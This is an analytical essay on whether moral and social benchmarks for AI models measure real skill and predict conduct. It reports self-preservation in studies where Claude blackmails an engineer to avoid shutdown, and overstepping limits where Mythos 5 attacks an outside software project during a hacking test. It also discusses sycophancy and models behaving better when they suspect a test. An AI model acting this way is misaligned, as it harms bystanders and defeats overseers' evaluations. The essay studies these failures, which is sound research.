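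Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are significantly better at moral reasoning than researchers had believed. They limit this conclusion to structured dilemmas and accept that models may still fail in messier situations. They also say that lists of criteria can't establish whether a recommendation follows logically from the reasons given for it.

The first finding is good evidence that models can identify the considerations people raise. But a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, so either this ability is easy to acquire or the judge accepts vague matches. Text similarity alone found a close match for only 53.5% of the human points across all 500 dilemmas, though this method can miss the same idea expressed in different words.

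The ratio of 2.26 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half of the points that only models made concern what Zhu and Lazar call practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting concrete steps. Many others concern uncertainty. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of a role, the models made 1,448 and the philosophers 1,330. The models also wrote longer lists. GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio, averaged about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with about 23 for the philosophers.

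The rise in scores after the rewriting is hard to interpret, because broader criteria are easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, ended up with 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 90.2%. Either the two models are about equally good at moral reasoning, or the new criteria are too broad to show the difference between them. The *MoReBench* experts had also written deliberately weak and mediocre arguments for 30 dilemmas, and scoring those with the new criteria would help show which explanation is right. If the weak arguments also got nearly 90%, the rewritten test would no longer separate good reasoning from bad.

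There is also a conflict of interest, since GPT-5.4 decided which criteria to rewrite and was one of the models being scored. Its score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average of 18.4, so the conflict doesn't seem to have inflated its score much. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 also rated the human criteria as less general than those written by models. But all three judges are language models, and may favor criteria that resemble their own writing.

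Zhu and Lazar point out that the models' scores lack a human comparison. The strong expert arguments in *MoReBench* can serve as a rough one. Taken at face value, their average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 are lower than any model's score in Zhu and Lazar's table. However, the scale is unclear, because the *MoReBench* paper describes scores from 0 to 100 but its printed formula runs from −1 to 1, where 0.53 would mean earning about 77% of the weight. The experts also wrote only about 500 words each, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

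I think Zhu and Lazar have shown that the low scores on *MoReBench* are weak evidence of poor moral reasoning, but they haven't shown that the reasoning is good. Their study also barely addresses the problem Kilov and colleagues raised, because a model that can list the considerations in a written dilemma may still overlook the children's clothes.

### Whether an answer key needs a moral theory

According to Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, any moral benchmark builds in assumptions about what morality is. The argument can be set out in four steps:

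1. To score an answer, a test needs a standard for better and worse answers.
2. The standard has to treat some features of a case as morally relevant, and some as more important than others.
3. Moral theories disagree about which features are relevant and how much they matter.
4. The standard therefore fits some theories better than others, and a high score partly measures agreement with those theories.

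Suppose the daughter isn't sorry, but thinks an apology would end the quarrel. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they improve people's lives, would consider how the apology would affect both women. A follower of Kant would object that a false apology is a lie, even if it works. A scoring list that gives three points for discussing the effects and one for discussing honesty favours the utilitarian, even though it doesn't mention utilitarianism.

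*Governing AI through character* uses the term "moral compression" for turning such disagreements into a score, a label or a ranked list. Compression lets people compare models, but it also determines which disagreements they can still see. Someone who reads that the model scored 88%, for example, won't know that the test undervalued honesty.

Even if every moral dilemma has a correct answer, the people writing the test still disagree about what it is. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the view of J. L. Mackie, the philosopher quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, who denied that values are objective.

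Its conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because every moral test needs some moral assumptions but not necessarily a whole theory. Utilitarians and Kantians agree, for different reasons, that beating someone for fun is wrong, and a test can use that agreement without choosing between their reasons. Test makers can therefore try to rely only on assumptions that nearly everyone shares.

### Scoring only what people agree on

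The simplest way to score a moral test is to keep only the cases on which people agree. Answers can then be scored by exact match, and a model that fails is clearly unsuitable for giving advice.

Testing only cases where people agree leaves out most of the questions that people need help with. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to her mother is usually unsure because there are reasons on both sides. Agreement also depends on which country the panel comes from. And we probably learn little about current models from the easy cases, because these models were trained on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong.

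### Scoring consistency

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that there can be no definitive moral answer key because reasonable people disagree, and that tests should assess whether answers are reasonable and consistent. Consistency is attractive because a tester can check it without knowing the right answer.

Google DeepMind researchers and academics proposed something similar in a roadmap published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, testers would vary the details of a case, both those that matter morally and those that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer only when a relevant detail changes. Testers would also vary the wording and format,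 since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions would be new and strange enough that a model couldn't rely on memorised answers.

Some researchers already vary the format systematically. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) puts every scenario to each of 22 models 60 times, using three wordings, two orders for the options and ten repeats of each combination.

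*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, a follow-up by most of the team behind the cat-rescue story, tests consistency on a much larger scale. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then listed them again after the team added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an old chat. A program measured how similar the lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but their content mostly stayed the same. A much smaller model did badly, so the measure can detect failure.

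This result is more encouraging than the earlier experiment. It doesn't contradict the finding by Shaw and colleagues that emotional text shifts judgements, even though some of the emotional stories are the same, because a model can list the same considerations both times and still weigh them differently. The average similarity could also be 0.85 even if one answer left out something serious, such as the fact that the user's mother had been violent.

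Testing for consistency doesn't show whether the answers are right. A model that always ignored the mother's interests would be perfectly consistent. The method also requires some moral judgement, since someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. The team had two experts check a sample, and they agreed almost completely. Such judgements are easy when the detail is the weather, but harder when it is that the other person is the user's mother. Most people think that family ties create special duties, while a strict utilitarian would say that they matter only through their effects.

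### Accepting several answers

*MoReBench* accepts opposite conclusions if the reasoning is good. It seems closer than the other approaches to how people judge advice, because they often respect a friend's reasoning without agreeing with the conclusion.

But someone still has to decide which reasoning is good. Nearly nine in ten of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, so their criteria may leave out considerations that matter more elsewhere. The test also penalises illegal advice, even though people disagree about whether to break the law in the Heinz dilemma by stealing the drug.

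Accepting several answers also makes it harder to fail a model for its conclusion. If the daughter's mother had asked her to stay away, a thoughtful argument for visiting anyway might meet most of the criteria. Test makers can add a large penalty for that conclusion, but this requires them to write an answer key, at least for the worst mistakes. That seems a reasonable compromise for advice to the public.

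### Naming the theory

Test designers can also specify a moral theory and score how well a model applies it. *MoReBench* includes 150 such cases, divided among five theories. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian reasoning and 64.8% on utilitarian reasoning, but 58.0% on virtue ethics, which defines right action as what a person of good character would do. They scored lowest, at 56.7%, on a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. RIET Lab also tested whether 12 leading models could apply a stated principle. It attributes much of their low scores to the output format and its own framing of the task. Zhu and Lazar make a similar complaint about *MoReBench*.

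*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) tests the reasoning of open models against a standard drawn from philosophers' writing on what an artificial moral assistant should do. Because the standard is explicit, readers who reject it can at least see what it requires.

Telling the model which moral theory to apply avoids most of the dispute over the answer key, but a good score shows only that the model can follow instructions about ethics. It doesn't show which considerations the model would raise by itself, and users seeking advice rarely supply a theory. The daughter who asked for help with a message, for example, has probably never thought about which moral theory she holds.

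## Whether general capability makes social tests redundant

The disputes over answer keys would matter less if developers could predict a model's social scores from its results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. To test whether they can, researchers score many models on many benchmarks, work out what the scores have in common, and check how closely scores on a particular test correlate with that shared component. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for safety tests, including some on morality. They worried that developers could pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

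1. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the first principal component, became each model's capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
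3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1.

### What the common factor means

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor. Language models show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on twelve tests, where the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a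 hard knowledge test.

A common factor describes how scores move together but doesn't explain why. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both, but the deep world is the only one where a model could gain social skill without its developer working on it.

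Reasoning models offer a rough way to tell the two apart, because their extra training mostly targets mathematics and code, but the evidence is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, generally do no better on theory-of-mind tasks than ordinary counterparts such as DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that the link between general and social ability is contingent. However, R1 did much better on one of the tests when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* found a benefit from reasoning.

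### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher one always means safer behaviour.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles a question about social groups | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
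| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the question | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS tracked general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test. Anyone who already had a model's general score would have learned little from its ETHICS score. But the more capable models were also more sycophantic, so anyone who expected models with more moral knowledge to behave more morally would have been misled by the general score. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn that each test needs to be measured separately.

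In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found something similar in 21 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with higher scores on two knowledge tests tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44).

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Its ethics tests correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. The study also compared two ways of predicting which questions a model would get right. One gave the model a single ability score for a pair of benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.012 when one benchmark tested ethics and the other capability, the same gain as for two capability benchmarks.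 The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

*MoReBench* seems to contradict this. Its moral reasoning scores correlated between −0.25 and 0.22 with tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. With only 14 models, however, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.7. In three model families the smallest model scored highest, possibly because it wrote out more of its reasoning and so met more criteria. Zhu and Lazar found that the wording of the criteria lowered scores, which is another reason for caution.

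The scoring method may explain some of the conflict. ETHICS matches answers to labels, as most capability tests do, while *MoReBench* uses an LLM judge. Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into those scored by an LLM judge and all others, and found that sharing a format predicted similar model rankings far better than sharing a subject did. A high correlation between a social test and a capability test can therefore arise partly because both are multiple choice.

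### Games and static tests

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia et al., 2025) compared eight open models on three kinds of test. The static tests, MMLU and BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems), used fixed questions. In the games, a partner reacted to what the model said. One game was Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it and another guesses. The cognitive tests each targeted one ability, such as working memory, theory of mind or emotional intelligence.

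Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the static tests and the games. Theory of mind and emotional intelligence correlated more strongly with the games than with the static tests, and for emotional intelligence only the correlation with the games was statistically significant. The emotional intelligence test was the original EQ-Bench, whose scores had closely tracked MMLU scores in Paech's study, so the same test can look redundant in one group of models and informative in another.

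Eight models are too few to show that the games and the static tests differ here. The study used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. With eight models, τ must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, so the 0.65 with games would be significant and the 0.60 with MMLU would not. Momentè and colleagues call the analysis speculative.

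*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 social games whose rules decide who wins. The models' overall ratings correlated at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro and at 0.89 with ToMBench, so general knowledge predicted success almost as well as a theory-of-mind test did. Knowledge tests predicted secret keeping less well. In Chameleon, players give clues about a secret word without revealing it to an impostor. How often a model kept the word out of its clues correlated at 0.85 with FANToM, which tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation. In Chameleon and a similar game, secret keeping correlated at only 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This is some of the best evidence that theory-of-mind tests add information, though it too comes from a small number of models, and seven of the ten have 32 billion parameters or fewer.

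Correlations across a small group of models can mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests in their first seven models, but only 0.02 once they had tested 18. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

### Ranking models that are nearly equal

The models' range of ability matters as well as their number. The models in *Safetywashing* ran from one with half a billion parameters, which can barely follow instructions, to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. The weakest of these will score lowest on nearly any test. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why benchmarks that cover many years of models correlate so highly. People choosing a chatbot usually face a much narrower range, because they are comparing a few good models.

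Suppose a social test correlates at 0.8 with general capability across all models. We can write each model's social score as

S = 0.8G + 0.6E

where G is general capability and E is everything else that affects the score. G and E are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. General capability then accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in S, and the other 36% is unexplained.

Now take only the leading models, and suppose that G is half as spread out among them. Its contribution to the variance falls to a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.16, while that of E stays at 0.36. The correlation becomes

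√(0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36)) ≈ 0.55

and general capability now explains only 31% of the variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the general score puts about 80% of pairs of models in the right order on social skill in the full group, but only 69% among the leaders, where a coin toss gets 50%.

The example assumes that leading models still differ as much in E, which may be false if their developers train them in similar ways. Some or all of E may also be measurement error.

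### Social questions about pictures and video

A visual test provides the clearest recent case of strong models failing at social inference. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. The answers depend on things a scene implies but doesn't show, such as why a runner has stopped chasing a bus. One social-role question, described in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), asks whether several people standing around an aircraft in a hangar are visitors or crew. The aircraft's access panels are open, which shows that they are crew. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered "visitors" on all three attempts.

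| Kind of question | People | Average of 25 models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | 97.0% | 36.1% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Space and physics | 94.9% | 32.6% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Patterns and context | 89.2% | 33.7% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |

Social understanding, which consists of theory of mind and social roles, was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models. In a separate run at their highest settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 45% on theory of mind and 47% on social roles, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 27% and 41%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35% and 37%.

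The full results resemble the worked example. Across all 25 models, the published scores imply a correlation of about 0.86 between social understanding and the average of the other three areas. But eight models average between 31% and 36% on those other areas, and their social scores range from 18.6% (Qwen3.8 Flash) to 32.4% (Gemini 3.6 Flash). Each social score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the exact order is unreliable, but a buyer could have learned almost nothing from a general score about which of the eight to choose.

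Much of the difficulty of the social questions seems to be visual. About three-quarters of them use video, compared with 37% of the other questions, and most models did worse on video. This difference probably explains about three points of the ten-point gap between the social questions and the rest. The heavier use of video may also favor the Gemini models, which received whole video files while most others received still frames. When Guo and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, misread intentions accounted for only 23% of those on theory of mind and 11% of those on social roles. Missed visual cues and misidentified people or objects were more common. Letting two Claude models re-examine the material with software tools raised their social scores by 18 and 22 points.

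We can therefore infer little from this result about a text conversation, in which the daughter describes the quarrel herself. But it shows that a model can be excellent at mathematics and code and still misread a scene that most adults understand at a glance.

### Evidence that would settle it

A decisive study would take a few dozen models of similar general capability and give them at least two tests of each social ability, in different formats. It would then check whether the tests still agree once general capability is removed. If two theory-of-mind tests each correlate at 0.8 with general capability and have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose they correlate at 0.82 instead. The correlation between the leftover parts is then

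(0.82 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 0.5

which would be good evidence of a separate skill. A result near zero would mean that the leftovers are noise or specific to each test. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar correction for future work. None of their eleven categories is theory of mind, emotion or culture.

Moral knowledge is the only area where the evidence already suggests that social tests are redundant, and only for tests with fixed labels. Developers could drop most of those tests and lose little. For theory of mind, the results on secret keeping suggest that tests are not redundant, but someone needs to repeat those experiments with more and stronger models.

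On emotion, the high correlation with MMLU comes from fixed-answer questions in 2023. Such scores were later found not to predict the quality of written replies, so the correlation is a poor guide to the skill users need. Several emotion scores from one judge may also repeat each other. In *CompanionBench* (2026), which rates 28 systems on ten companionship skills, emotional validation correlates at 0.997 with the other nine combined. The skills may go together, or the judge may be scoring them all from one overall impression.

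Evidence is thinnest for culture, but most of it suggests that general capability doesn't make social tests redundant. In *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of cultural facts, a Qwen model that ranked second on two general fact tests ranked eighth, while GPT-5.2, which ranked seventh on one of those tests, ranked third. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) reports almost no correlation between what models know about a culture and how respectfully they answer questions about it. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) rates six models from 1 to 5 on whether their behaviour suits Arab culture. Allam-7B, a small model built for Arabic, scored 3.47, nearly as high as GPT-5 at 3.55. With only six models, this result could be luck, but if it holds up, developers can achieve cultural competence with the right training data, without a more capable model.

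## Whether test scores predict how models treat people

A social test can measure something that mathematics scores don't reflect and still predict a model's behavior poorly, because a model that understands the mother may still side with her daughter.

### Training for the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic examined the link between judgement and action by changing how a model learns. Earlier tests at Anthropic had put Claude in fictional ethical dilemmas as an agent, able to use software tools as well as write replies. Claude could protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something plainly wrong. It could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown in one dilemma, and sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in others. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The team trained copies of it on different material and ran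 the dilemmas again.

| Extra training material | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much material | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to improve the answers | 19% |

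Training on cases like those in the test improved the score but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The training therefore made the test less informative about how models behave elsewhere. The same could happen to any public social benchmark whose questions developers can imitate.

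Training on advice carried over further. In those conversations the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it, but the training still improved Claude's own conduct as an agent. It used about a twenty-eighth as much material as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did best in the audits. This gives some reason to hope that good moral reasoning leads to good conduct. But the training hardly helped without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

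The study also contains something close to a written test that predicts conduct. The team trained experimental versions of Claude on documents about that statement. Versions that remembered the statement better also gave better answers to open questions about values and resorted to blackmail less. But these versions had received different amounts of training, and more training would improve both memory and behaviour. A quiz on the statement might not predict how another company's model behaves. The blackmail also took place in a test, with a fictional engineer.

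### Saying that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

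In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case with simulated tools and no internet connection. During long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue its task or asked it about the attack.

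With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three runs out of 25. Mythos 5 could evidently hold back, but it did so only when ordered to, even though it could have reached the same conclusion from the facts it already had. Users rarely give such orders, and the daughter, for example, is unlikely to tell the model not to take her side.

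Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that he used AI tools as evidence that he was an AI. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found, from any model, pointed towards the target being simulated, and Mythos 5 produced the most. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. If they are right, a moral test that only asks for a judgement will miss the problem, because the model has nothing to gain from a convenient answer.

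The team then built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attempted an attack in any run. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse if those obstacles disappeared.

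The rate of such conduct also depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, and a later search found a fourth. UK AISI's count of nine in 43 covers one model and uses a broader definition of misconduct, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, they are too far apart for a single percentage to describe how often Claude behaves this way.

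All of this concerns hacking tasks, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other situations. But the general pattern of a model knowing something but not acting on it matches the earlier results on culture and on predicting what story characters will do.

### ImpactBench

A benchmark released in October 2026 comes much closer to the daughter's situation. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) scored ten models on 809 metrics adapted from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes one behaviour to look for in a conversation, and a model passes by showing the behaviour if it is desirable (460 metrics) or avoiding it if it is undesirable (349 metrics).

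One of the team's example metrics measures whether a model invites people to think a choice through for themselves. A metric of this kind goes through four stages.

1. Claude Opus 5 drafts the metric from the source benchmark, and experts on the team check it. The definition sets out what counts. Here the model has to invite the user to weigh the options by their own priorities, so a comparison that the model writes itself isn't enough.
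2. GPT-5.6 Sol writes three scenarios, each of which gets a teenage and an adult version. In one, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and wants the model to choose.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner for up to six turns. It improvises, but has set objectives at certain points, such as stressing at turn three that the enrolment deadline is close.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. It isn't told whether the behaviour is desirable. A program then turns its answer into a pass or a fail.

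Each model has six conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540 (809 × 6 × 10). The overall scores are averages over thousands of conversations, but a model's score on one metric is based on only six, so it can only move in steps of about 17 points.

| Area | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
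| Mental and emotional health | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Culture and identity | 70.8% | 36.1% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The models differed much more in avoiding undesirable behaviour than in showing desirable behaviour. Scores for desirable behaviour ranged from 59.2% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) to 75.1% (GPT-5.6 Terra), a spread of 15.9 points. On avoiding undesirable behaviour, the same two models scored 29.8% and 68.4%, a spread of 38.6 points. In social relationships, the spread on avoiding undesirable behaviour was 66 points. Someone who chose a model by how helpful it sounds could easily miss these larger differences.

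Several of the failures would matter to the daughter. Models almost always dealt constructively with a user's underlying grievance (98.3% of conversations), but they avoided excessive flattery in only 36.7% and encouraging isolation in only 23.3%. In one conversation, a simulated user complained that her sister had given her unwanted advice about her troubles at work. Gemini 3.7 Flash first said that it didn't understand people as a human does. When the user kept comparing it with people, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

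The judge's decisions seem reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Nineteen outside experts reviewed some of the conversations, and the judge matched their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This figure appears to come from only 36 conversations, since four metrics had several reviewers, who each read nine conversations per metric, and 30 matches out of 36 would be 83.3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 68% to 92%. The experts also often disagreed with each other, and on those four metrics two reviewers gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time.

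The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It came second on both overall scores, behind another GPT-5.6 model. Claude Sonnet 5, which played every user, came third on desirable behaviour. Neither result proves favouritism, but rerunning the test with a different judge and simulated user would help check for it.

One group of metrics, which tests whether models intrude on a user's planning, looks faulty because no model passed any of its seven undesirable-behaviour metrics in any conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to audit those criteria before blaming the models.

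### What a simulated user leaves out

The simulated users had instructions to make the model fail and to change tactics if it resisted. Experts on the team rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 61 of the 86 conversations they checked. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use. The pressure may matter less than expected, though. In a small experiment, removing the adversarial guidance lowered the rate of detected failures from 39.8% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

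Claude also wrote the users for all ten models' conversations. An angry teenager written by Claude may behave differently from a real one, even though the team's experts found 81% of the sampled conversations at least somewhat realistic. Six turns are also too few for dependence to develop, which usually takes weeks if it happens at all.

The main limitation is that a simulated user has no life outside the conversation. If a model helps a simulated daughter write a message to her mother, nobody can find out whether the message worked, because the mother doesn't exist. ImpactBench scores behaviour that experts think is good or bad for people, and describes its metrics as proxies for effects on users. The experts may be wrong about some of these behaviours. For example, a model that tells a hesitant person which job to take would fail a metric on respecting autonomy, even though the advice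 might leave the person better off.

ImpactBench also doesn't compare its results with the models' scores on tests of theory of mind, emotion or moral reasoning. It measures conduct more directly than those tests do, but it can't show whether their scores predict conduct.

### Trials with people

OpenAI and MIT ran a trial to find out how chatbot use affects loneliness and dependence (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The 981 participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. At the end, participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on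 the chatbot, and compulsive use.

After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, the team found that the neutral voice left them 0.04 points less lonely than text did, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the engaging voice 0.03 points less lonely. These effects are about a twentieth or less of the standard deviation in participants' loneliness at the start, which was 0.77. Emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

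People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw others less, and were more dependent on it. The team had not assigned them to use it more, so long conversations could cause loneliness, or people who were becoming lonely could have talked to it more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused the fall. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

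Everyone in the trial used GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the results whether a model with better social scores would have done people more good. The closest comparison is between the two voices. OpenAI's instructions made one more emotionally responsive, but it was no better than the other at reducing loneliness.

A later experiment is directly relevant to the daughter's quarrel. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports a study in *Science* in which people talked to an AI about real, unresolved conflicts. When the AI was sycophantic, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The study measured how the model's behavior affected people, which suggests that sycophancy scores may be more useful than most social scores. But people who are willing to repair a relationship may still not repair it.

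Research on manipulation most clearly separates what a model does from how it affects people. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, money and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured the model's propensity to manipulate by counting how often it used manipulative cues. They separately measured how far participants changed their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it, compared with people who had only read information cards.

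One model could try many manipulative tactics and persuade nobody, while another persuades people with a few well-chosen ones. A developer that only counted manipulative cues in transcripts would see the first model as the greater danger. Social benchmarks need experiments that measure both the cues and their effect on people, to check whether the cue count, which is easier to obtain, predicts the effect.

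Each experiment had two groups that talked to the model and one that didn't. If the participants were spread evenly, each group had about 370 people, roughly enough to detect a difference between 50% and 60% of people changing their minds. A single experiment could miss smaller effects that could still matter a great deal across millions of users.

### Models that suspect a test

A score can also mislead because the model recognises the test. People behave better when an examiner is watching, and a model that has learned what safety tests look like may do the same. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 10% of conversations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 80% of tests, its score will be

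0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model almost never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will give harmful advice close to 10% of the time. A newer version that has the same habits but recognises 95% of tests would give harmful advice in 1.45% of them. Its developer could report that harmful advice had fallen by half, although users would notice no difference.

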